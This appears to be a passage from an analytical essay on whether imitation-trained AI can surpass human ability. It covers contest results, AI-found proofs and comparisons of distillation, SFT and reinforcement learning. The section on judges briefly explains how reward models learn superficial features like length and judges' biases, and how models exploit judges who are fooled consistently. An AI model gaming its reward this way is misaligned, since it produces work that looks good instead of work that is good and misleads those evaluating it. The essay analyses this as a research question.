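The solution beat every contestant, and the hard part was seeing which methods fit the problem. Those methods are all in textbooks and the organisers had their own solution, so the result did not go beyond collective human knowledge.

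### Contests without a known best answer

In some contests, contestants can beat the people who set the problem. In the heuristic contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder, contestants write programs for an optimisation problem too large to solve exactly, and the score depends on how good the programs' answers are. The setters may have a good method in mind, but they don't know the best possible score.

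OpenAI's model came second in AtCoder's 2025 heuristic final after running by itself for ten hours under the same rules as the human contestants, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, won with a score about 9.5% higher than the model's, GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reports.

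A later AtCoder heuristic contest was shorter, at four hours, and open to many more people. An agent from Sakana AI finished ahead of all 804 human participants, and its algorithm also outperformed the problem setters' intended solution. However, someone with a month to work on the problem might have done better.

### Contests in 2026

OpenAI won both divisions at AtCoder's 2026 finals. The heuristic final had one problem and ran over two days. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) required contestants to wait at least five minutes between submissions and barred overnight submissions. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers chose a problem meant to favour people. Dębiak, who had won the year before, guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match OpenAI's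 score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict.

The algorithm final consists of five problems that require exact solutions. OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter it in 2025. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists 900 points each for problems A and B, 1,500 for C, and 2,500 each for D and E. The OpenAI system solved all five and scored 8,300 points, while the best of the 12 human finalists scored 4,300. No human solved C or E, so the top human must have solved A, B and D.

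Different problems were hard for the system and for the human contestants. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), the system solved A, B and C quickly, although no human solved C. It took about three hours to solve D, which at least one human also solved. A single rank doesn't show this kind of difference, because a system can be well above the best human on one problem and only slightly ahead on the next.

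*RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO in Shanghai. It was the lightest of the three models in its family. *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports that Huawei also announced a perfect score. Only seven of the 666 human contestants scored 42.

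InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that the companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam and had to submit within a set period. Xiaohongshu said that the rules forbade human help and that the IMO's organisers graded its proofs. According to the same report, an investor, Deedy Das, gave the problems to four other AI models, and all four scored 42, the maximum. The IMO can therefore no longer separate the best systems from one another or from the best students.

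*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that an NVIDIA system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 IOI, compared with 498.27 for the best human. The ICPC has no 2026 result yet. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gave the dates of the finals as 15 to 20 November 2026, but the ICPC now lists them for 4 to 9 April 2027.

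By 2026, AI systems had passed the best contestants in programming and matched them in olympiad mathematics. But the contestants had a time limit. If the human-level ceiling is set by the best author on each task, that author would have as much time as the work needs. Dębiak's guess of a few more days suggests that the two levels can be quite close.

### Problems whose answers nobody had

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, which The Information covered in *How OpenAI Beat Math*. The papers solved or made progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), says the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The Xena Project reported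 in November that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

A problem can stay open because it is hard or because few people have tried it. Some of the 372 problems may have needed only a fairly direct combination of known results that nobody had bothered to make, and such a solution would add little to what people collectively know. Solutions to problems that specialists have worked on for decades are better evidence.

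One result comes from the theory of algorithms. The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, takes a number of steps proportional to $n \log n$ for $n$ measurements. The best known method for multiplying two $n$-digit numbers took about as many, and the mathematician David Harvey noted in October that people widely believed it could not be beaten. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) describes algorithms for both tasks that take very slightly fewer steps, which OpenAI published on the day of the large release. On 24 November the company settled how many steps the Fourier transform needs in the standard model of such computations. The minimum is about $n\sqrt{\log n}$. For a million measurements, $\log_2 n$ is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, although the reduction in practice also depends on constant factors.

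This result counts against the view that a language model only reproduces the consensus of its training text, because the most common answer for multiplication was wrong.

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP, released by Anthropic and then OpenAI on 23 November 2026, settled a problem from the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that look almost the same. For a two-by-two table of numbers,

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix} = ad - bc, \qquad \mathrm{perm}\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix} = ad + bc$$

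For larger tables, the determinant and the permanent are both sums, with one product for every way of choosing a single entry from each row and column. The determinant gives half of these products a minus sign. The signs make it possible to simplify the table row by row without changing the answer, so the work grows roughly as $n^3$. This shortcut doesn't work for the permanent, and the best known general methods take around $n2^n$ steps. For a 30-by-30 table, the determinant takes about 27,000 steps and the permanent about 32 billion.

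Mathematicians had long suspected that no method could close this gap, but they couldn't prove it. The new theorem shows that no sequence of additions and multiplications whose length grows only as a power of $n$ can compute the permanent. Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean. His fellow complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the theorem "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

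The same month brought a proof, found with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 and which governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread. One consequence is that the number of primes below any $x$ above 2,657 differs from a standard estimate by less than

$$\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

When $x$ is a trillion, the estimate is about 37.6 billion and the error is at most about 1.1 million. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so a good predictor of mathematical text would have guessed it was true, but no text contained a proof.

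These results exceed the highest human-level ceiling, the sum of human knowledge. Mathematicians had not proved the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years.

### What was new in the invariant subspace result

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that answers a question about infinite-dimensional spaces. That month, the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that an internal model had found the argument, Anthropic's researchers had confirmed it, and a formal version had passed computer proof checkers.

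The question is whether every bounded operator on a separable complex Hilbert space, the standard infinite-dimensional setting with lengths and angles, has an invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space. An operator is a rule that maps each vector to a vector and respects addition and scaling. An invariant subspace is a collection of vectors, closed under addition, scaling and limits, that the operator maps into itself.

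With finitely many dimensions (at least two), the answer is always yes, because every operator $T$ has an eigenvector, a nonzero vector $v$ that it only stretches, so $Tv = \lambda v$ for some number $\lambda$. The multiples of $v$ form an invariant subspace.

In infinitely many dimensions, an operator can have no eigenvector. One example is the shift, which moves every entry of an endless list one place along:

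$$S(x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots) = (0, x_1, x_2, \dots)$$

The shift has an invariant subspace, because it turns lists that start with 0 into lists that start with 0. For decades nobody could prove that every operator on a Hilbert space has one, or find an operator that doesn't.

For an operator $T$ to be a counterexample, combinations of $x, Tx, T^2x$ and so on must come arbitrarily close to every vector, whichever nonzero vector $x$ we start from. This is because those combinations, together with their limits, form an invariant subspace containing $x$, and a counterexample has no invariant subspaces except the zero subspace and the whole space. The shift fails this test for any list that starts with 0, while the operator in Claude's paper passes it for every nonzero vector.

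Some of the groundwork dates from the 1970s and 1980s, when Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators without invariant subspaces in other infinite-dimensional spaces, where vectors have lengths but no angles between them. A model trained on mathematical text would have had their methods to draw on, but nobody had constructed such an operator on a Hilbert space before this result. The model would also have had a reason to expect the opposite answer, because in 2023 Enflo, one of the leading experts, posted a paper arguing that every operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace.

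### Whether the proofs stay within human concepts

Byrnes argued in July 2026 that language models' mathematics had stayed within concepts people already had, citing how quickly specialists could follow it. The autumn's results are a harder test of that view, and the invariant subspace paper mostly fits it. It is five pages long, and mathematicians had defined every concept in the question long before.

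AI proofs fit existing mathematics partly because of how people choose the problems. A question mathematicians wrote down is already in terms they understand, and a model doesn't need a new theory to settle it if familiar tools are enough. IMO graders found Google's 2025 proofs "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow", which are qualities a contest rewards. To test whether AI systems can produce new concepts, people would have to ask for them or pose a problem that existing concepts can't solve.

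Much of the best human mathematics would also fail Byrnes's test. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found the first method for deciding whether a number is prime that was fast, used no randomness and relied on no unproved assumptions. Their nine-page paper used mostly elementary algebra. Specialists understood it within days, but the result still went beyond what anyone had known.

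Byrnes's observation is better evidence for a narrower claim about where the models' concepts come from. A system that proves theorems about Hilbert spaces in the usual vocabulary very probably learned that vocabulary by imitation, which supports his view that imitation supplies most of what a finished model knows. But this gives no reason to think that the model can't use the vocabulary to reach results that the people who developed it never reached.

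Machine checking may also weaken the pattern. Until recently, other people had to learn the unfamiliar ideas in a proof before they could check it. Lean can now confirm that each step follows even if no person understands why the argument works. But it doesn't distinguish routine steps from brilliant ones, so it can't settle the dispute. Only specialists who have read the proof of VP ≠ VNP closely can judge whether it contains a new concept.

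### Training, search and scale together

These results can show whether a whole system passed a human-level ceiling. That system may include the model, the program that runs it, many parallel attempts and a checker. It is much harder to tell from the results which part was responsible, because the companies have disclosed little about their training.

The companies have disclosed a mixture of methods. OpenAI credited its 2025 IMO score to general-purpose reinforcement learning and to more test-time compute, the computation a system spends while answering. One of its researchers said the model thought for hours, whereas the company's first reasoning model had thought for seconds. Google used new reinforcement learning techniques for the same contest, but it also let the model explore several solutions in parallel, gave it access to a collection of high-quality solutions and added hints on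 how to approach IMO problems. Google's ICPC system ran several agents that proposed programs, tested them and revised them based on one another's attempts. At AtCoder in 2026, OpenAI used a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program around it to increase test-time compute.

Sakana AI's winning agent used several existing frontier models and extra computation to search for a solution. Its advantage over a single answer from any of those models came from how it used them. The models had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the win doesn't test what imitation alone can achieve.

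With a reliable checker, search can turn a very low success rate into a respectable one. Suppose a model proves a typical open problem once in 100,000 attempts, and the system makes 10,000 attempts at each problem. It then solves a share of

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^{10{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

which is close to the share of problems on which OpenAI's model made progress in October. The attempts could all take place behind a single prompt. If reinforcement had raised the success rate to that level from one in a billion, the same search without reinforcement would have solved about 0.04 of the 4,000 problems, which in practice means none. If the base model already succeeded once in 100,000 attempts, reinforcement would have added nothing that mattered here. These numbers are invented, but the published total is compatible with both cases.

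Pretraining was also changing. By Pachocki's figures, the OpenAI model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics was a much better predictor of text than GPT-4. To separate the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning, a developer would have to run the base model on the same problems with the same search, checker and budget, and count how many it solved. Google and OpenAI did not report such a score in their contest announcements.

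## How far systems trained only by imitation can compete

NVIDIA has published more than Google or OpenAI about what each stage of training contributed to its contest results. Ginsburg and colleagues tested their programming models after every stage, and they used only supervised fine-tuning to prepare their largest model for the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics. The model beat the best human contestant, but whether that counts as a success for imitation depends on what the model imitated.

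A system trained only by imitation may have learned entirely from human-written text, or by distillation from a model trained with reinforcement learning. In the second case, rewards helped shape the text it copied. Either system can also search when in use, by making many attempts and keeping those that pass a check. Search doesn't change the model's parameters, but the check supplies information about success that imitation doesn't. Testing whether imitating people has a human-level ceiling requires a system that learned from human text alone, and such systems are now hard to find.

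### NVIDIA's programming models

The researchers collected 22,000 contest problems and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write worked solutions. They trained a small model, with 30 billion parameters but only 3 billion used per token, on 1.2 million of these solutions for three passes. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding only programs that earned full credit. They also trained a large model, with 550 billion parameters, on about 478,000 solutions for one pass, and used no reinforcement learning on it in this project.

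The table shows average scores for a single attempt, as percentages. LiveCodeBench Pro is a collection of hard contest problems.

| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, at the start | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| Small, after SFT | 46.7 | 47.3 | 70.7 |
| Small, after SFT and reinforcement | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Large, at the start | 45.5 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| Large, after SFT | 50.7 | 57.4 | 74.5 |
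| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.3 | 65.8 | 69.5 |

Out of 600 points on the IOI, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised the small model's score from 130 to 280, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 291. When the researchers skipped SFT, 30 steps of reinforcement learning raised the score only from 130 to about 149.

This experiment compares a lot of imitation with very little reinforcement learning. Each step used 1,024 attempts, so the final small model's 39 steps used about 40,000, less than 1% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million. Each attempt could also run to 255,000 tokens, with a single reward at the end. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning couldn't replace SFT with this amount of training, and Ginsburg and colleagues claim no more than that. It didn't test a run as long as DeepSeek's.

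Search added much more than reinforcement learning did. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs, and a selection procedure submits ten different ones. The contest's judge scores each part of the problem. The next round's prompt includes those scores and some of the earlier programs, so the model can work on the parts it hasn't solved. Five rounds use up the 50 submissions that the IOI allows. On the 2025 problems, this raised the small model's average to 468 points, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3, and the large model's to 502. On the ICPC problems, where the judge only accepts or rejects a program, the large model went from 9.0 solved problems to just 9.6.

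### The system that beat the best human

For the 2026 contest, the researchers trained the large model on solutions from GLM-5.2, a stronger model than the previous teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The large model's single-attempt score on the 2025 problems rose to 59.4%. Storing its parameters at lower precision then cut the score to 52.8% but let it write 3.7 times as fast, which was worthwhile because the system depends on many attempts. The first four rounds worked as before. In the last round, the model wrote 1,000 programs for each problem, and the system ran them on 100 test inputs, ranked them with a scoring script the model had also written, and submitted the top ten.

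The system scored 535.4, while the best human scored 498.27. It kept to the contestants' time and submission limits and had no internet access, but it ran on up to 760 GPUs, and the run was unofficial and not supervised by the IOI. Five later runs with the standard procedure averaged 521.7, and the lowest scored 495.0, just below the best human.

This system's training went beyond imitating people. Both of its possible teachers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2, are reasoning models. The large model started from a checkpoint that had already been through RLVR, which included programming, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on the model family. The small model was also a capable reasoner at the start, scoring 89.1% on AIME 2025. In addition, the search used the judge's scores as feedback. The result does show that a developer can specialise a model for a contest without further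 reinforcement learning, provided that earlier reinforcement learning has produced a strong starting point and a strong teacher.

### Copying DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek ran a more direct comparison between distillation and reinforcement learning in January 2025. It fine-tuned six open models on 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, without any reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B solved 72.6% of AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt. The same base model reached 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. Even a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, about three times GPT-4o's 9.3%.

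The reinforcement run here was long, so too little training is a weaker explanation than it is for NVIDIA's result. The distilled model learned from a much larger model's discoveries, while the reinforced one had to make its own. In Mistral's similar comparison with a 24-billion-parameter model, distillation won by much less. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports averages of 60.7 for the distilled version and 58.9 for the reinforced one.

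Reinforcement can also do better than imitation. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model to find the best explanation for some observations, one by reinforcement and the other by SFT on synthetic explanations of problems from the same pool. The reinforced copy did better on every held-out task. With a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement did better on 9 of 11 tasks. The quality of the examples probably explains much of the disagreement between these studies. A small model gains a lot by copying DeepSeek-R1 and less by copying explanations no better than those it could learn to produce itself.

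DeepSeek did not treat the two methods as rivals. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that adding reinforcement to the distilled models could improve them substantially.

### A thousand examples

Two projects soon showed that a model could learn to reason at length from far fewer examples. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose 1,000 hard and varied questions, with reasoning generated by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. Training on all 59,000 examples they had collected gave no substantial further gain.

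A technique called budget forcing raised the score to 56.7%. When the model produces the signal to stop reasoning, the program replaces it with the word "Wait", which often leads the model to check its work and find a mistake. The gain levels off after about six repetitions, and too many can send the model into a loop. Taking a vote among many answers from the original model did not match this score.

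In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same model on 817 problems and reported that its score on the same contest rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. Fine-tuning it instead on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions lowered the score to 6.5%. They argue that the model had already learned the mathematics in pretraining and needed only a few good demonstrations of how to use it. They selected solutions for clear structure and frequent checking. Some came from people and others from models such as DeepSeek-R1, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of human examples from that of machine ones.

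The exact scores are somewhat uncertain, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and the two papers report scores ten points apart for the model they both started from.

Both results now look modest. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses 3 billion parameters per token, a tenth as many as s1 or LIMO, and scores 92.4% on AIME 2025. It also earned 35 out of 42 points on the 2025 IMO problems. For supervised fine-tuning, its developers used about 4.4 million mathematics solutions and over 800,000 examples of writing or checking proofs, all from other models. They then put it through several rounds of reinforcement learning and distillation. A thousand examples are enough to get a model to reason at length, but developers have needed far more training to make it reason this well.

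### Reasoning written by people

In all of these projects, at least some of the examples came from reasoning models. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could write examples that worked as well.

The base model Qwen2.5-32B, given worked examples in its prompt but no further training, solved 5.4% of 256 problems from recent American contests. Fine-tuning it on 20 solutions by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview raised its score to 17.1%, and fine-tuning on 50 raised it to 19.3%. A non-reasoning mathematics model more than twice its size scored 11.7%.

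The researchers then asked former contest mathematicians to solve the same 50 problems and write down their thinking in detail. Their solutions averaged about 2,700 tokens, much longer than a textbook's. A model fine-tuned on them solved 5.5% of the test problems. The volunteers revised their solutions three times. They marked wrong turns with phrases such as "But wait", added simple special cases, and put the steps in the order someone might discover them. None of these changes helped, and models fine-tuned on the revised solutions solved between 3.9% and 5.0% of the test problems.

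It isn't clear what the human solutions lacked. QwQ solutions with wrong final answers worked just as well as correct ones, so correctness doesn't explain the difference. Telltale phrases don't explain it either, since removing the ten most common ones from QwQ's solutions made little difference. Du and colleagues suspect that the volunteers' styles varied too much for the model to learn a consistent pattern from 50 examples. In line with that explanation, the score rose to 10.0% when another language model rewrote the human solutions. QwQ's text may also have been easier to imitate because QwQ belongs to the same family as the model trained on its solutions.

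This is the closest available test of learning to reason from people alone, but it is too small to show what would happen with a million careful human records. The success of the 20 machine-written solutions is also partly evidence for the value of human text. Twenty examples can't teach much mathematics, so most of the ability they brought out must have come from pretraining.

### Large base models

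A better test would measure what a base model at the scale of today's leading systems can do with no reinforcement learning and no reasoning model to copy. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports scores for a 550-billion-parameter base model. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the model solved 82.0% of MATH benchmark problems, compared with 57.6% to 68.4% for four other large base models. It correctly answered 50.0% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, and 85.0% after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

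These tests consist of short questions, so they don't show how a base model would do at the IOI or on a task that takes hours. The model that scored 82.0% also didn't learn only from people, because NVIDIA's pretraining data included synthetic web text and examples in the style of SFT data for programming, science and general questions. A clean experiment would need a very large model pretrained on text from before chatbots became common, which few developers have a commercial reason to build.

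### Whether a student can pass its teacher

*DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation is effective and takes little compute, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A common version of this view is that distillation can help models catch up with the best existing ones but not surpass them.

Models trained to imitate another model mostly score below it. On AIME 2024, the 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.6% and its teacher 79.8%. s1 scored 56.7% and its teacher 60.0%. NVIDIA's large model scored 59.4% on the IOI after learning from GLM-5.2, which scored 66.0%. Yue and colleagues saw a distilled model gain patterns of reasoning that were new to it, but those patterns came from its teacher.

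A student can do better when it has several teachers with different strengths. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist versions of the model and combined them by on-policy distillation. In this method, the student writes its own answer, and a teacher then scores every token $y_t$ by how much more likely the teacher would have been to write it:

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

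If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the token gets a score of +1.10 and becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05 and the student 0.5, the score is −2.30 and the token becomes less likely. The student gets a signal at every token, as in ordinary imitation, but it trains on text it generated itself, so it learns how to continue after its own mistakes.

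The combined model scored 54.0% on a set of command-line tasks, compared with 50.0% for the specialist. NVIDIA suggests that skills from office work carried over. Similarly, in work by Abreu and colleagues, a model that imitated a group of artificial authors beat each of them by drawing on all of them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the student closed only 17% of the gap to its teacher. NVIDIA attributes this to the student rarely writing the kind of reasoning that the teacher could have encouraged. On-policy distillation, like reinforcement learning, therefore depends on the student already producing useful reasoning some of the time.

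Distillation has not replaced reinforcement learning at NVIDIA either. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes a model that was trained with reinforcement learning first and then distilled from four specialist models. Some of its scores peaked after a few steps of distillation and then fell.

A developer can also train the student on only the teacher's best work, much as in rejection fine-tuning. A teacher that solves a typical problem 20% of the time will succeed at least once in 16 attempts on about 97% of such problems, and a student trained only on the successes could learn to succeed far more often than 20% of the time. NVIDIA used this method to prepare example programs for its graphics chips, testing several candidates for each task and keeping the fastest correct one. But the test used to select the examples acts as a reward. If the student then becomes the next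 teacher and the developer repeats the process, the result is a simple form of reinforcement learning, even though every update trains the student by imitation.

The claim about the frontier holds fairly well when a student copies one teacher's ordinary output. It is weaker when there are many teachers, and it fails when the student copies only outputs selected by a reliable check. The claim also concerns the frontier of AI systems, which is different from the human one. For example, NVIDIA's contest system was distilled from a model that was better at a single attempt, but with search it still beat every human contestant.

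### Imitating people for longer

Some alignment researchers hope to build capable agents by imitation alone. They accept that today's imitators can't do long research projects, but think this is because these systems don't imitate people well enough. People learn as they work, so a faithful imitation of a person over several months would have to learn too. These researchers therefore want an algorithm that predicts people accurately over much longer periods, with prediction still its only objective.

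Critics reply that a model can copy how people work something out over seconds, but not how they come to understand a new field over months. They compare expecting the second to training a predictor on AlphaZero's progress from beginner to strong player and hoping it will continue the trend to superhuman play. If developers add a separate method for learning on the job, the agent is no longer a pure imitator. One defender answers that a future imitator could continue AlphaZero's progress without using its training method, if it had the same simulator and played about as many games.

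That answer is coherent, because the prediction objective does not prevent a model from predicting a learner, but the training data would be hard to get. If someone narrated a 1,000-hour project at 40 words a minute, the record would be 2.4 million words long, more than double the longest text in Nemotron 3 Ultra's training. Hardly anyone keeps such records, and the volunteers' solutions suggest that people struggle to write down their thinking in a form a model can use even for one contest problem. No one has tested the proposal at a scale that would matter.

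### What a developer gives up without reinforcement

The best evidence on the cost comes from Nemotron 3 Ultra, because NVIDIA reports scores for the same model after SFT, after RLVR and after the final distillation:

| Test | SFT | RLVR | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 85.1 | 84.5 | 88.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 85.5 | 87.4 | 89.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 63.5 | 65.8 | 71.7 |
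| Humanity's Last Exam | 19.7 | 25.6 | 26.7 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 34.5 | 44.5 | 54.0 |
| BrowseComp (searching the web) | 14.3 | 31.0 | 44.4 |
| TauBench Telecom (customer service) | 55.7 | 82.7 | 92.9 |
| OmniScience (not guessing when unsure) | 4.8 | 46.3 | 78.7 |

RLVR made almost no difference in contest mathematics and programming, as with NVIDIA's small programming model. It mattered far more when the model had to act over many steps or admit that it didn't know something. A model trained by imitation has trouble learning to admit ignorance from examples, because it and its teacher don't know the same things. When the teacher answers confidently, the model may learn to answer confidently too, even on subjects where it can only guess.

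Better examples might recover some of the loss. NVIDIA's web-search specialist model reached 51.0% on BrowseComp after SFT on records of searches with good management of limited memory. The final model got most of its later improvement on that test by learning from the specialist. But the specialist started from an existing Ultra checkpoint, so these results don't measure the effect of SFT alone.

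The SFT column also understates how much performance would be lost without any reinforcement learning. The model's SFT examples came largely from reasoning models, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale for mathematics and GPT-OSS-120B for programming. A developer that trains only on such examples still benefits from other companies' reinforcement learning.

Comparing DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which share a base model, gives the closest available estimate of how much performance a system loses when it has no reasoning model to copy. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%. Their ratings on Codeforces, a programming contest site, were 1134 and 2029, ahead of about 59% and 96% of human participants. Reinforcement learning can't explain the whole gap, because the two models also had different SFT data and DeepSeek-R1 writes much longer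 answers. Base models have improved since then, so the gap on these tests may now be smaller.

How much a developer loses by training only by imitation therefore depends on whether it has a stronger model to copy. A company that does might lose only a point or two in contest programming, but 10 to 27 points on the command-line, web-search and customer-service tests. It would also use much less computation, which is why NVIDIA's contest team chose SFT for its largest model. The company with the strongest model has none to copy, so its loss is probably closer to the gap between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

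## Tasks that no automatic check can grade

Most of the evidence so far comes from mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. No such program can grade an essay, a piece of medical advice or a choice of research project. Developers can still use reinforcement learning on this kind of work, but the reward has to come from someone's judgement, and the judges' limits may limit the model.

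### What judges can recognise

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to give higher scores to the responses they prefer. In the standard version, the difference between two scores predicts how often people prefer response A to response B:

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

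Suppose 60% of judges prefer a long, confident answer that is wrong to a short one that is right. A reward model trained on their comparisons learns to score the wrong answer 0.41 higher, and training then pushes the language model towards similar answers. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that such reward models tend to learn superficial features, such as length, formatting and the judges' biases.

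Judging a piece of work can be easier than producing it. Someone who can't write a good joke can often tell which of two jokes is funnier, so a model trained on that person's choices could become funnier than the person.

How much a model can improve by training on a judge's verdicts depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. Suppose 10% of a model's research plans are sound, and a judge accepts 80% of the sound plans and 20% of the unsound ones. About 31% of the accepted plans are sound. If the judge's mistakes are random, judging the accepted plans again independently and keeping those that pass raises this share to 64%, and a third round raises it to 88%. If the same unsound plans fool the judge every time, the share stays at 31%. Rewarding the model for accepted plans would then raise the share of sound plans it writes from 10% to about 31%, but no further. In this case the model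 is limited by the judge's ability to recognise sound plans, which may be well above the judge's ability to write them.

### Grading against written criteria

Gunjal and colleagues tried to make judgements more reliable by breaking them into parts. For each question, a language model looked at a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria that a good response should meet. Another model then judged the responses against these criteria. If $c_j$ is 1 when a response meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

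$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. With one criterion of each type, a response scores 0.90 if it misses only the optional one and 0.66 if it misses only the essential one. RLVR is the special case where the only criterion is a correct final answer. In the version that worked best, the judge read the criteria and gave one overall score out of ten instead of adding up the weights.

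The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with grading criteria written by doctors, and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Reward from a judge's overall impression | 23.9 |
| Reward from a judge who also sees a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Reward from machine-written criteria, without reference answers | 32.0 |
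| Reward from criteria written by people | 34.8 |
| Reward from machine-written criteria, based on reference answers | 35.9 |

Human expertise was more useful here as a standard for judging the model's own attempts than as a set of answers to imitate. This fits the idea that a model can improve more from having its attempts judged than from copying, but the test favours the criteria-based methods because it also grades responses against criteria. The same small model, GPT-4o mini, also judged responses in both training and testing. The shared judge can't explain the whole gain, since a reward based on its overall rating of each response did much worse.

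Written criteria can also help where an answer key exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes criteria that penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions even when the final answer is correct. It also cites a study in which combining rewards from answer keys and criteria worked better than using either alone.

Writing remains difficult to train for. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) says that models trained on open-ended writing without a reliable check tend to produce fluent but poor text. It proposes learning a reward that recognises expert writing, but such a reward would still depend on the experts' taste.

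### What training on mathematics carries over

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested over 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved in other areas. Models trained with reinforcement learning carried their gains over more often than models trained with supervised fine-tuning. If reinforcement learning on mathematics made models better at everything, developers might not need to grade open-ended work.

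To compare the two methods directly, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of mathematics problems in two ways. One copy imitated correct solutions by a larger model, and the other learned by GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The table shows average scores on three groups of four tests. The last group covers skills such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation:

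| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The paper gives 60.0 for reinforcement on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.

The clearest difference is that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) damaged the model's other skills and reinforcement learning did not. The model's instruction-following score fell from 69.2% to 42.3% after SFT but barely changed after reinforcement learning, at 70.0%. More than half of reinforcement learning's average gain on non-reasoning tasks came from one conversational test on which the model had started at 10%, so the gain may partly reflect better-formatted answers. All twelve tests also have answers that a program can mark.

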